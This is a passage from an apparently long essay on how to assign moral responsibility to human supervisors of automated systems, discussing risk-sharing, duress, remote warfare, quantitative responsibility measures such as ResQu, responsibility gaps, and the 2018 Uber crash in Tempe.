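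The claim about responsibility often goes unnoticed alongside the other two. In September 2026, United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* pointed out that an algorithm has no career to lose, no reputation to protect and no conscience to trouble, and concluded that responsibility must remain with people and institutions. The conclusion is sensible, but the reasons differ in kind. People can be sanctioned through their careers and reputations, whereas a conscience is part of the capacity for guilt. The untraceable contractor was to blame despite having no sanction to fear.

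Taleb and Sandis's argument implies that people can be responsible for risks they do not share. They say people act immorally when they put others at great risk but accept responsibility only if nothing goes wrong. If people who bore none of the losses were not responsible for them, this criticism would not apply to bankers who gambled with other people's savings. The argument supports giving supervisors a reason to be careful and making the company pay, but it does not support the idea that supervisors must be in danger to be responsible.

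### The costs of exposure

Exposing supervisors to sanctions can make them too cautious. Suppose a faint alert signals real danger only once in 10,000 times, and grounding the drone costs the company and its customers 500. Landing prevents an expected loss of 100, so it is not worthwhile. But a supervisor who pays 3,000 for a missed error and nothing for a needless landing gains slightly by grounding the drone, and will do it every time. Similarly, a doctor penalized only for missed diagnoses could override a hospital's automated system and send healthy patients for unpleasant tests.

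Supervisors who share the risk can also be punished for bad luck. A check catches 80% of errors, so even supervisors who check every plan will miss one error in 5,000 flights on average. Taleb and Sandis say that bad luck is no excuse if it was reasonably foreseeable, and in a sense this was, because the supervisors knew that the check was imperfect. But they had no better check to make, so they are no more to blame on the flight where they missed an error than on the thousands of flights where there was no error to find.

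Large penalties would drive away supervisors who have savings and a realistic view of the odds. If supervisors had to pay for the whole harm, even a perfectly diligent one would owe an average of 1,000,000 for every 5,000 flights. The job would then go to people who underestimated the danger or had nothing to lose, and the threat of a penalty would have little effect on either group.

An employer can avoid much of this by penalising the skipped check instead of the crash. In the example, the employer could audit one flight in ten and deduct 20 from the supervisor's pay for each missing check. That would add an expected 2 to the existing 0.8 cost of skipping, which is enough to make checking worthwhile. Diligent supervisors would face no additional penalty, however unlucky they were. The weakness is that an audit can show that someone opened the landing plan, but not that they thought about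 it.

### Fear, duress and self-defence

A supervisor's own safety affects which excuses they can use. Fletcher describes a court case in which a gunman on the running board of a cab threatened the driver, who jumped out while the cab was still moving near a crowd of pedestrians. The court excused the driver. Fletcher thinks the jump created an unreasonable risk, but that we can't fairly demand that a man stay in a car with a gun pointed at him.

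Fletcher distinguishes excuses like this one from justifications. A justification, such as self-defence, makes an action permissible. An excuse, such as duress, leaves the action wrong but makes it unfair to blame the person who gave in to the pressure. Both are often available to people in danger.

Suppose Amira's and Ben's buses are both returning to the depot without passengers. On each route, an empty lorry blocks the road, the bus's brakes fail, and the only way to avoid a crash is to steer onto a verge where a cyclist is resting. Amira would probably die in the crash. She panics, steers onto the verge and breaks the cyclist's leg. We might wish she had been braver, but few of us could be sure of doing better. Ben steers onto the verge too, but he can't say that he feared for his life, because he saved only an empty bus.

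Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, similarly conclude that drone pilots at a safe distance are plausibly culpable for errors and oversights that might be excusable on a battlefield. In their view, all combatants have the same duties, but the need to survive gives soldiers at the front some leeway in how much care they take, and a pilot thousands of miles away has no such need. Remote pilots also usually have more rest and more time to think.

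The same is true of a drone supervisor, with some qualifications. Many supervisors, such as the one watching forty drones through the night, have neither rest nor time. Some are also under pressure, even at a desk. An agency's threat to withhold a month's wages after any late delivery might partly excuse a supervisor who hesitates over an ambiguous alert, but not one who ignores a clear warning that a drone is about to hit someone. A threat to kill the supervisor's family would be duress in the full sense.

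Safe supervisors can also act in defence of others. If Ben's bus had been full, he might have been justified in taking the verge. Rebera and Wood note that a drone pilot who holds fire may endanger allied soldiers or civilians, so caution can do harm. The supervisor in version four faced a civilian form of this problem, since a drone left hovering on a failing motor would eventually fall.

Ignorance is still an excuse however far the supervisor is from the danger, as it was for the contractor who believed the flights were recordings. Fletcher's example is a man who honked his horn in dense fog to warn a tug that it was heading for the shore. He could not have known that the captain was expecting a signal to guide him into port and would steer towards the sound.

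### Killing without risk

Remote warfare is the hardest test of whether safety demands more restraint, because some theorists think that fighting from safety removes the right to use force at all. The best known of them, the legal scholar Paul Kahn, writes in *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015) that, figuratively, "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill".

Kaempf, in *Postheroic U.S. Warfare and the Moral Justification for Killing in War*, sets out the reasoning in more detail. Soldiers fight because their leaders order them to, and the traditional view does not hold them responsible for the war. Their permission to kill one another therefore can't rest on personal guilt or the justice of their cause. It rests on self-defence, since each side endangers the other. If one side can kill from complete safety, its soldiers are no longer defending themselves and lose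 that permission. Kaempf's clearest example is the war over Kosovo in 1999, in which the US military suffered no combat deaths. Kahn calls the problem "the paradox of riskless warfare", because armies have always tried to achieve the safety that would make their killing illegitimate.

Philosophers call a related worry the asymmetry objection, and it need not lead to a complete ban on force. *Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles and the Asymmetry Objection* (2012) argues that once one side's advantage reaches a certain level, war may no longer be justified and some form of policing may be the only option left. That would demand much more restraint, because police must normally try to arrest people before using lethal force.

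McMahan (2012), in *Foreword to Killing by Remote Control*, objects to Kahn that soldiers who intervene to stop a massacre in another country are under no threat until they arrive. If only self-defence could justify killing, they would have to wait for an attack before using force, and the killers could stop them from acting by not attacking them. Kahn allows intervention when the local parties are already fighting each other, but that still excludes the case in which the victims can't fight back. McMahan concludes that Kahn has misidentified what justifies killing in war. The objection succeeds because the soldiers' reason to act is the danger to the victims, which is the same whether the soldiers fight in person or from a desk.

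Bradley Strawser goes further and argues that armies have a duty to use drones. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, quoted in Olsthoorn's *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022), people who order others to do something good must not expose them to potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. He assumes that the safer means is just and does not make the world worse. If Amira can supervise the buses equally well from the office, the principle implies that her employer should not put her on board merely to make her share the risk, since that would only add another person who could be hurt.

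The proviso about justice matters because commanders can make their soldiers safer by putting other people in greater danger. NATO's bombing campaign in the Kosovo war killed about 500 civilians. Olsthoorn quotes the military ethicist Martin Cook, who said that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. Michael Walzer argues that soldiers must accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians. Luban (2011), in *Risk Taking and Force Protection*, discusses Walzer's example of a soldier who shouts a warning into cellars in case civilians are sheltering there, although the warning could also alert an enemy.

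Olsthoorn replies that armed drones can remove this conflict. Because nobody is on board, a drone can fly lower and slower than a piloted aircraft, which should help its operators tell civilians from fighters. If a piloted aircraft would endanger its crew and more civilians than a drone would, using it would only prove the crew's courage. Olsthoorn concludes that a good soldier is someone who uses violence with restraint, whether or not they also accept risk.

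Safety makes restraint easier because it gives people more options. Rebera and Wood recount that in 2023 Ukrainian drone pilots were hunting a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, through a trench when he raised his hands and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trick but hesitated. Their officers conferred and ordered him taken prisoner, and he was guided to the Ukrainian lines. Many Ukrainian drone crews work near the front, so the pilots may not have been safe in general, but Anitin could not have killed them while they decided. A soldier who met him in the trench and suspected a trick might have had no time to find out.

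So a safe operator and a soldier in a trench can have the same duty to do no more harm than necessary, but it can require more of the operator because the operator needs to do less harm. For the same reason, it requires more of Ben than of Amira when only she would die in the crash. People who are safe still do not have to give up a legitimate aim. Walzer sympathises with the poet Robert Graves, who declined to shoot an enemy soldier he saw bathing during the First World War, but the rules of war did not require Graves to spare him.

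Moving Ben to an office would be a civilian equivalent of the Kosovo bombing if it gave him a worse view of the road. His employer would have made him safer by putting the passengers at greater risk, and would owe them a better camera, a slower bus or a supervisor on board. If his view is just as good, the move has not increased their risk, and they have no complaint merely because he is safer.

Removing the risk to operators can also encourage people to start dangerous activities. Olsthoorn points out that armed drones may kill fewer civilians than piloted aircraft would on the same mission, but that governments also use drones in places where they would never send a pilot. There, drone attacks should be compared with not attacking at all. McMahan warns that safer weapons may make both just and unjust wars more tempting. Similarly, a delivery company that would not ask a helicopter pilot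 to fly through a storm might send a drone, and the people below would lose the protection that a pilot's refusal used to give them. The supervisor should then be as willing to ground the drone as a pilot would have been to refuse the flight, and the company should not penalise the supervisor for the late parcel.

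## Measuring the supervisor's causal share

Under the NESS test, a person's inaction either is a cause of a crash or is not. That is enough to clear the supervisor in version three, who could not have landed the drone in time. But people who investigate accidents or design control rooms often want to know how much the supervisor contributed, and computer scientists and engineers have proposed several ways to quantify this. Some measures apply to a single past accident, while others estimate a supervisor's contribution over many decisions.

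### Counting the changes that would make one person decisive

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, start with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have prevented the victory by voting the other way. If the candidate wins 11–0, no single vote made the difference, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody's vote was a cause of the victory. Chockler and Halpern therefore count how many other votes would have to change before one particular vote became decisive. If *N* is the smallest number of such changes, the voter's degree of responsibility is

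1 / (*N* + 1).

In the 6–5 election, *N* is 0 and each winning voter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch first, so each voter scores 1/6. Anyone whose act was not a cause scores 0.

Suppose two supervisors, Chen and Dana, are watching the same failing drone and neither does anything. If either could have landed it alone by pressing a button, each scores 1, because either press would have prevented the crash whatever the other supervisor did. If the software lands the drone only when both press, Dana's inaction would have to change before Chen's press could prevent the crash, and vice versa, so *N* is 1 and each scores 1/2.

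If a landing needed ten presses and nobody pressed, each supervisor would score only 1/10. A company could lower all its supervisors' scores by making its drones harder to stop, without improving its own conduct. The lower score doesn't halve Chen's blame either. Although pressing alone would have failed, Chen didn't know what Dana would do, and pressing a button takes almost no effort.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which the measure matched people's judgements fairly well. In a game where members of a group counted triangles, it predicted how much responsibility people would assign to each member, and was more accurate than either a simple test of whether the member had changed the result or a model based on how far off the member's count was.

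Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure of responsibility. Someone who votes for the winner in a 100–99 election scores 1, the same as the only voter in a 1–0 election, but may reasonably feel less responsible. The measure also gives equal scores to two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can hold 999 pounds, although the first seems to have done more to make it collapse.

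Some philosophers doubt that one thing can be more of a cause than another. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* compares the black beans in a dish, a large ingredient that the cook could replace, with the coriander, a small one that the cook could not. It is unclear which contributes more overall. *More of a Cause?* (2019) argues that causation only appears to come in degrees. 1/(*N* + 1) still measures how close someone came to being decisive, but these objections are a good reason not to treat it as a measure of how much that person caused.

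Counterfactual measures can also require a lot of computation when people and machines move continuously. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) develops an alternative based on how much one party's movement reduces the actions open to another. For example, a drone that descends in front of a cyclist may leave the cyclist no option but to brake.

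### Adding knowledge and cost

The supervisors in versions one and two both have a degree of responsibility of 1, because each could have prevented the injury by pressing the button. But one understood the alert and the other never saw it. Chockler and Halpern capture this difference with a separate "degree of blame", which is the average of a person's degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely each seemed. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and none knows which rifle holds the only live bullet. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

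If the supervisor in version two, busy reading messages, would have put the chance of a failing motor at one in a thousand, their degree of blame is 0.001. If we instead use the beliefs they would have had if they had been watching the screen, it is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern recognise that courts may care about what a person should have known, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. But the formula works with either set of beliefs, so it cannot settle the dispute between Zimmerman, who would excuse much unwitting carelessness, and Sher, who would not. Beckers's *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* also includes both a causal and a knowledge condition in a formal definition.

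Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, add the alternatives and what they would have cost. Let *d* be the amount by which, according to the person's own beliefs, an alternative would have reduced the probability of harm. Let *c* be the extra cost of that alternative, and *M* a constant larger than the cost of any available action. The degree of blameworthiness is then

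*d* × (*M* − *c*) / *M*,

and if there are several alternatives, the one that gives the highest figure counts. The cost matters because we don't usually blame a man for letting someone die if he could have saved them only by giving up his own life.

Suppose the supervisor in version one thinks that ignoring the alert carries a 40% chance of injuring someone and that landing carries a 2% chance, so *d* is 0.38. If *M* is 100 and a late parcel costs 1, the supervisor's blameworthiness is about 0.38. If landing would cost the supervisor a month's wages, counted as, say, 60, their blameworthiness falls to about 0.15. In version four, a guided descent seemed no more dangerous than waiting, so *d* and the supervisor's blameworthiness are both 0. The Chockler-Halpern measure gives the same press a score of 1 for the descent onto that pavement, because the drone would not have begun that descent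 without it.

This formula comes much closer to ordinary moral judgement, but only because someone has already made a moral judgement in choosing *M*. The larger *M* is, the less a person's own losses excuse them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that this choice is somewhat subjective. Before we can use the formula, we have to decide how much a supervisor must give up for a stranger.

### The ResQu measure

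In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) think 1/(*N* + 1) is of limited use to designers because it describes a past event with known details. A designer needs to estimate how much a supervisor will contribute, on average, to future decisions. The ResQu measure estimates this from how unpredictable the supervisor's choices remain once we know what the machine recommended.

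The measure relies on Shannon entropy, which quantifies uncertainty in bits. To calculate the entropy of a choice, we multiply the probability *p* of each option by −log₂ *p* and add up the results. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A choice that goes one way 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and one that always goes the same way has 0.

Let *X* be the human's choice and *Y* the system's classification. H(*X*) is our uncertainty about the choice when we know nothing about the classification, and H(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The human's share of responsibility is

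Resp(*X*) = H(*X*|*Y*) / H(*X*).

The top line is easiest to calculate as H(*X*|*Y*) = H(*X*,*Y*) − H(*Y*), where H(*X*,*Y*) is the entropy of the two taken together.

Suppose software labels half of all proposed landing spots "safe" and half "unsafe", and a supervisor accepts or rejects each one. The supervisor follows each label 80% of the time. There are four combinations: safe and accepted (40%), safe and rejected (10%), unsafe and accepted (10%), and unsafe and rejected (40%). Together they have an entropy of about 1.72 bits. The label accounts for 1 bit, leaving 0.72 bits. Since the supervisor accepts half of all spots, H(*X*) is also 1 bit, so the supervisor's share is 0.72/1, or 0.72.

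| How often the supervisor follows the system | Supervisor's share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0.00 |

The share depends on how hard it is to predict which decisions the supervisor will overrule, as well as on how many they overrule. Someone who overrules one label in five scores 0.72 rather than 0.2, because we can't tell in advance which labels they will overrule.

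Douer and Meyer also calculate what a perfectly rational supervisor's share would be. If the machine is set to the same priorities as the supervisor, the share depends mainly on how well each can tell dangerous cases from harmless ones. The human share drops below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good at this by their measure, and is close to zero when it is more than three times as good. Different priorities raise the human share. For example, a machine that calls nearly everything dangerous is less helpful to a less cautious supervisor, however good its sensors are. A supervisor working with a machine three times as good might have a share of less than 10% if both need about the same strength of evidence to raise an alarm, but 40–50% if their thresholds differ more than tenfold.

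A supervisor in the loop and one on the loop can get the same score, because both combine the same information and have the final say. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference is not always as large as people think. Baum and Laux think the person's causal role differs in kind, and a case the model leaves out supports their view. If the supervisor falls asleep, a drone that needs approval waits, while one that acts unless vetoed carries on. The model leaves this case out because it ignores time and assumes that the supervisor always makes a choice.

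### Two laboratory experiments

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. In the first experiment, 60 students acted as quality inspectors in an imaginary factory where 40% of the items were defective. Each item appeared on screen as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so students could not be sure which items were defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict, and the student then accepted or rejected the item. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective item.

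Half the students saw rectangles whose heights overlapped so much that they were weak classifiers. The other half had an easier task and were strong classifiers. Every student judged 100 items with a weak system, which was right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong system, which was right 87% of the time. The weak and strong systems were as good at telling items apart as the weak and strong students respectively. Douer and Meyer then compared the optimal human share, according to the model, with the share they measured from the students' choices:

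| Student | System | Optimal share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The students relied more on the strong system than on the weak one, as predicted. But students who were weak classifiers trusted the strong system far too little and took on almost four times the optimal share, which Douer and Meyer attribute to overconfidence. These students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light.

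In the second experiment, 30 students, all weak classifiers, used two strong systems. One had the same threshold as in the first experiment. The other was far more cautious and caught 99.6% of defective items, but also flagged 65% of the good ones. The model predicted that students should take a causal share of 73% with the cautious system, and they took 85%. With the less cautious system they took 43% instead of the optimal 12%, which closely matches the first experiment.

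Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98, which means that they rose and fell together but not that they were equal. The predictions ranged from 12% to 87%, while the measured shares ranged only from 43% to 85%. A designer who expected weak supervisors to defer to a strong machine would have greatly overestimated how much they did.

The students also rated their own contribution, and their average ratings followed the measured shares closely. On a seven-point scale, weak classifiers in the first experiment gave themselves 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one. Their opinion of the system influenced these ratings more than their actual contribution did. The questions were about reliance and contribution rather than guilt, and students lost only points for mistakes, so the ratings are weak evidence of how responsible someone would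 feel for a broken shoulder.

The weak classifiers' extra responsibility benefited no one, because it came largely from overruling a system that was better at the task than they were. A regulator who required humans to have at least a 40% share of every decision would have approved of their performance, even though the requirement would have made the factory's products worse.

### Why a high share is not a high degree of blame

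A supervisor who decides on every landing spot by tossing a coin scores 1, the highest possible share. A supervisor who inspects every spot carefully and finds that the software is right 99% of the time scores 0.08. A supervisor who approves every recommendation without looking scores 0, and so does one who always does the opposite, because their choices are equally predictable.

The formula gives these results because it includes what the human chose and what the machine recommended, but not whether either was right. Suppose the software is right about 95% of landing spots and makes the two kinds of error equally often. Erin checks every spot and overrules the software in exactly the 5% of cases where it is wrong. Felix overrules it in 5% of cases picked at random. Both score 0.29, but over 1,000 spots Erin makes no mistakes and Felix makes about 95.

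A low average share also doesn't show that a supervisor was powerless. Suppose a supervisor approves every spot, including one where the camera plainly shows a child, and the drone injures the child. The supervisor's ResQu share is 0. But if rejecting the spot would have prevented the injury, the Chockler-Halpern score for that approval is 1, and the supervisor meets the control condition. An investigator who used only the ResQu score would excuse the supervisor because of their habitual carelessness.

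*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a case at an Israeli dairy in which complete deference is the best policy. When an alert shows that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. A faulty sensor gives a false alert about once a month across 30 containers, and flushing a container that still holds milk costs about 5,040 shekels on average. The operator can look inside the container first, but this takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production if the alert was true. Even when the operator suspects a mistake, there is a 99.8% chance that the container is empty, so pressing the button has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for looking. Because always obeying the alert is the best policy, the operator's ResQu share is 0.

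Douer and colleagues asked five employees how responsible an operator was for ruining 2,000 litres of milk by obeying a false alert. A control-room operator thought the person in the story had little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar answers. Douer and colleagues acknowledge that these interviews are only anecdotes, with one person in each job.

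The managers complained that the operator should have consulted the shift supervisor, who had filled that container half an hour earlier. The dairy calculation doesn't include this option, and a quick question would have taken much less time than a 15-minute inspection. But the dairy's figures imply about 144 true alerts a day, so an operator who asked about every one would interrupt the shift supervisor thousands of times to catch a single false alarm. The operator deserves blame only if something about this alert looked wrong, and nothing in the story suggests it did. The zero share therefore leads to the right verdict here, but only because obeying the alert was reasonable, since an operator who obeyed alerts out of laziness would also have scored 0.

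Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, begins with the intuitive idea that how responsible we are for an outcome depends partly on how much we contributed to it. Talbert (2024), in *Blameworthiness and Causal Outcomes*, argues that blameworthiness, at least, does not depend on such causal relations. Suppose two drone supervisors ignore identical alerts, and one drone hits a pedestrian while the other falls into a hedge. Only the first supervisor caused an injury, but both showed the same disregard for other people, and Talbert's view explains why they seem equally blameworthy. The causal difference determines what each is to blame for. If a supervisor's omission has a Chockler-Halpern score of 0, then the omission did not cause the harm, but a score above 0 does not determine how much blame the supervisor deserves.

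Numerical shares are more useful for dividing compensation than for assigning blame, since Chen and Dana each score 1 when either could have landed the drone. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes giving each party involved in deploying an AI agent a weight between 0 and 1, based on causal contribution and foreseeability, and assigning the remainder to institutions. Courts don't always divide compensation, however. Chockler and Halpern point out that, under the American rule of joint and several liability, when two people break a $100 bottle, its owner can recover the full $100 from one of them if the other has no money.

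### How often the machine consults the supervisor

A supervisor's causal share depends heavily on how the system is built. Chiodo and colleagues classify designs by how often the machine requests human input that can change the result. In trivial monitoring, where the supervisor can only let the machine proceed or halt it, it never requests such input. In an endpoint action, it does so once, at the end, as when a drone offers several landing spots and the supervisor picks one. In an involved interaction, it requests input repeatedly and uses it in its later work. A supervisor might tell the drone which streets to avoid, choose between the routes it then proposes, and adjust the landing spot on the way.

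This classification depends on what the person can change, whereas ResQu measures what the person's choices add in practice. The two can differ. Chiodo and colleagues cite the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, whose system formally involved an endpoint action, although courts treated it as if the human were only monitoring it. A ResQu share near 0 would be a reason to suspect that a person's role is smaller in practice than on paper, but a careful supervisor of a very reliable system would also have a low share.

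ResQu is harder to apply when the supervisor and the system interact over several steps. If a supervisor tells a route planner to avoid a school and then accepts the route it proposes, the acceptance may be completely predictable from the proposal. A calculation based only on that last step would give the supervisor a share of 0, even though the supervisor's instruction shaped the whole route.

Each design has its own weaknesses. People doing trivial monitoring are especially prone to fatigue and automation bias because they have so little to do. An endpoint action concentrates the risk in one decision, so a confusing display or a short deadline can ruin that decision. An involved interaction gives people more chances to notice errors, but it can exhaust them, and many small exchanges may still have little effect on the result.

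Chiodo and colleagues treat the 2018 Uber crash as a failure of trivial monitoring. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before the collision. It misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly a human reaction time. The driver had been looking down for about six seconds. On the Chockler-Halpern measure, the driver's failure to respond to the warning scores 0 if no response could have prevented the collision by then, but the earlier failure to watch the road scores 1 if an attentive driver would have braked in time. Anyone calculating a causal share must therefore first decide which omission to assess.

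Chiodo and colleagues recommend involved interaction where possible, partly because each question put to the human reveals something about what the machine is doing. The questions divide a single opaque process into a chain of smaller ones, which makes the result easier to explain. But a longer chain makes it harder to establish which human answer or machine step led to a failure, and therefore who is legally responsible. Trivial monitoring makes the human's actions easy to see but leaves most of the machine's work hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable.

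"Unavoidable" may be too strong. If a company keeps full records and can rerun its software, investigators can change one answer and see whether the drone still crashes, which is essentially Chockler and Halpern's test. But a different answer would have led to different questions, and nobody can be certain how the supervisor would have answered those. The simpler designs can also mislead because they seem clear. In version four, an investigator would immediately find that the supervisor pressed "approve", but would learn almost nothing about why the drone offered only that spot.

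When nobody can identify the decisive step, Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Some workers who developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, had been exposed to asbestos by several employers and could not show which exposure had caused it. The courts made each employer liable in proportion to its share of the exposure, even though it might not have caused the disease. A similar rule could compensate a pedestrian harmed after a long exchange between a supervisor and a drone, but it would not show that either the supervisor or the company was to blame.

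## Gaps in responsibility and misplaced blame

An inquiry into a failed automated system can mistakenly clear everyone or blame whoever was closest to the machine. Much of the philosophical debate began with the worry that some harms seem to warrant blame although no one meets the conditions for it. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Matthias on learning machines

Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons is one version of the worry. Andreas Matthias had published a more general one in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which covers any machine that goes on learning while people use it:

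1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts about it and can control its behaviour.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The manufacturer can predict how it will behave if people follow the instructions, and an operator who ignores the instructions takes over the responsibility.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
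4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be responsible for what it does.
5. Unless the machine itself can be responsible, nobody is.

Matthias concludes that we must either give up such machines or accept harms for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

He supports the third step by showing how programmers lose control as their techniques change. In a conventional program, a programmer writes every rule and can look up the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read as rules. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and repeats those that earn a reward, so mistakes are part of the method. A system that is still learning after delivery makes some of those mistakes among the public.

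The fourth step is weaker, because "predict" can refer to a specific harm or to a general kind of harm. A company whose drones learn from experience can predict that some of them will occasionally choose a bad place to land, even if it can't predict that one will choose a particular school playground next Tuesday. The knowledge condition usually requires only that people could foresee the general kind of harm, and by that standard the company knew enough.

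### Four gaps and the wish for retribution

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias described only one of several gaps, the culpability gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody deserves blame or punishment.

They call another the moral accountability gap. It arises when people can no longer explain to one another why they acted as they did, as when a supervisor can say only that the software recommended the pavement. The public accountability gap is a similar problem in government, where officials can't explain an official decision to citizens. An active responsibility gap can exist before anyone is hurt, because the people who design and run a system may not realise what they ought to guard against, or may lack the means or motivation to do it.

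Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace these gaps to the way organisations and laws divide up work, as well as to learning software, so a drone with entirely predictable software could produce three of the four. Khomkhunsorn, in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts gaps in accountability and active responsibility. Version three of the drone case fits this view. Somebody may well be to blame for an alert that came two seconds before the crash, but the pedestrian will struggle to get an explanation, and perhaps nobody at the company thought it was their job to ask how long a supervisor needs to react.

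In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher argues that after a harm, people have a strong tendency to look for a culprit who deserves to suffer. As robots cause more harm, people will look for culprits among the robots and those who made or used them. But robots can't deserve retribution, and the people involved often won't have done anything bad enough to deserve it. This creates a retribution gap, in which people want someone punished but no one deserves it. Danaher sees a risk that people will be scapegoated, and that public trust in the law will suffer if courts refuse to provide a scapegoat. He also thinks opponents of retributive punishment might welcome the gap as a chance to persuade others to abandon such punishment.

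### Those who doubt the gap

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argue in *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (2017) that our everyday ideas about responsibility can handle these cases. They define a gap as a situation in which it seems fitting to hold people to account to a certain degree, but either nobody qualifies or people qualify only to a lesser degree. A gap can therefore be partial, as when a death seems to call for severe blame but the inquiry finds only a minor oversight.

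They think there are few such cases, because negligence and recklessness already cover people who didn't intend or foresee a particular harm. Someone who knowingly releases an unpredictable machine among pedestrians is reckless if the risk is unreasonable. Someone who didn't know how unpredictable it was, but should have found out, is negligent. In both cases, the unpredictability that Matthias offers as an excuse is part of the reason the person is at fault.

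Daniel Tigard gives a different reason in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). Holding someone responsible can mean judging their character, asking for their reasons or imposing a sanction, and he thinks these practices are flexible enough that we can still find a target when one of them fails. He allows that we might hold a machine responsible in some of these ways, for instance by correcting it. That shows we can always do something after an accident, but not that anyone deserves blame, so the culpability gap Matthias described largely remains.

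Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), asks those who claim that responsibility gaps exist to say exactly when one occurs and why it would be bad. He thinks they have done neither convincingly. The relatives of the dead in Sparrow's argument may want someone to blame, but it isn't obvious that the world is worse when no one is to blame for a harm.

The sceptics seem right about most actual systems, which people release with known faults and under commercial pressure. But suppose a company tests its drones thoroughly, gives supervisors ample time, and publishes an honest estimate of a very low risk that the town accepts. A drone then falls for a reason that nobody could have discovered beforehand. Nobody is to blame, but blame seems no more appropriate here than when a properly tested medicine causes a rare reaction. The injured person needs treatment, money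 and an explanation. Danaher's point still applies, since many people will want a culprit anyway and may blame the supervisor, whose name is on the shift log.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how an operator with little control over an automated system often takes the blame when it fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the company behind it.

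One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but an indicator on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, because the indicator showed only that the valve had received the command to close. The operators misjudged the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. Many accounts of the accident focus on operator error, although the panel had misled the operators.

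A nominal supervisor can become a crumple zone without anyone planning it. A company automates a task and keeps a person to approve the results, perhaps because a regulator or customer expects one. The system usually works, so managers give that person more to approve and less time for each item. The records still show each approval under that person's name. After an accident, investigators look for the last human decision and find the approval, but the decision to triple the workload may be in a budget that nobody connects with the accident. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) warns that rescue services using drone swarms will repeat this pattern unless they define in advance what each role is responsible for.

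### The crash in Tempe

The most closely studied case of a supervisor who took the blame is the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents for the US government. By law, the NTSB looks for causes and does not assign fault.

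Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Its software tracked Herzberg until the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
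| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path, too late to steer round |
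| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

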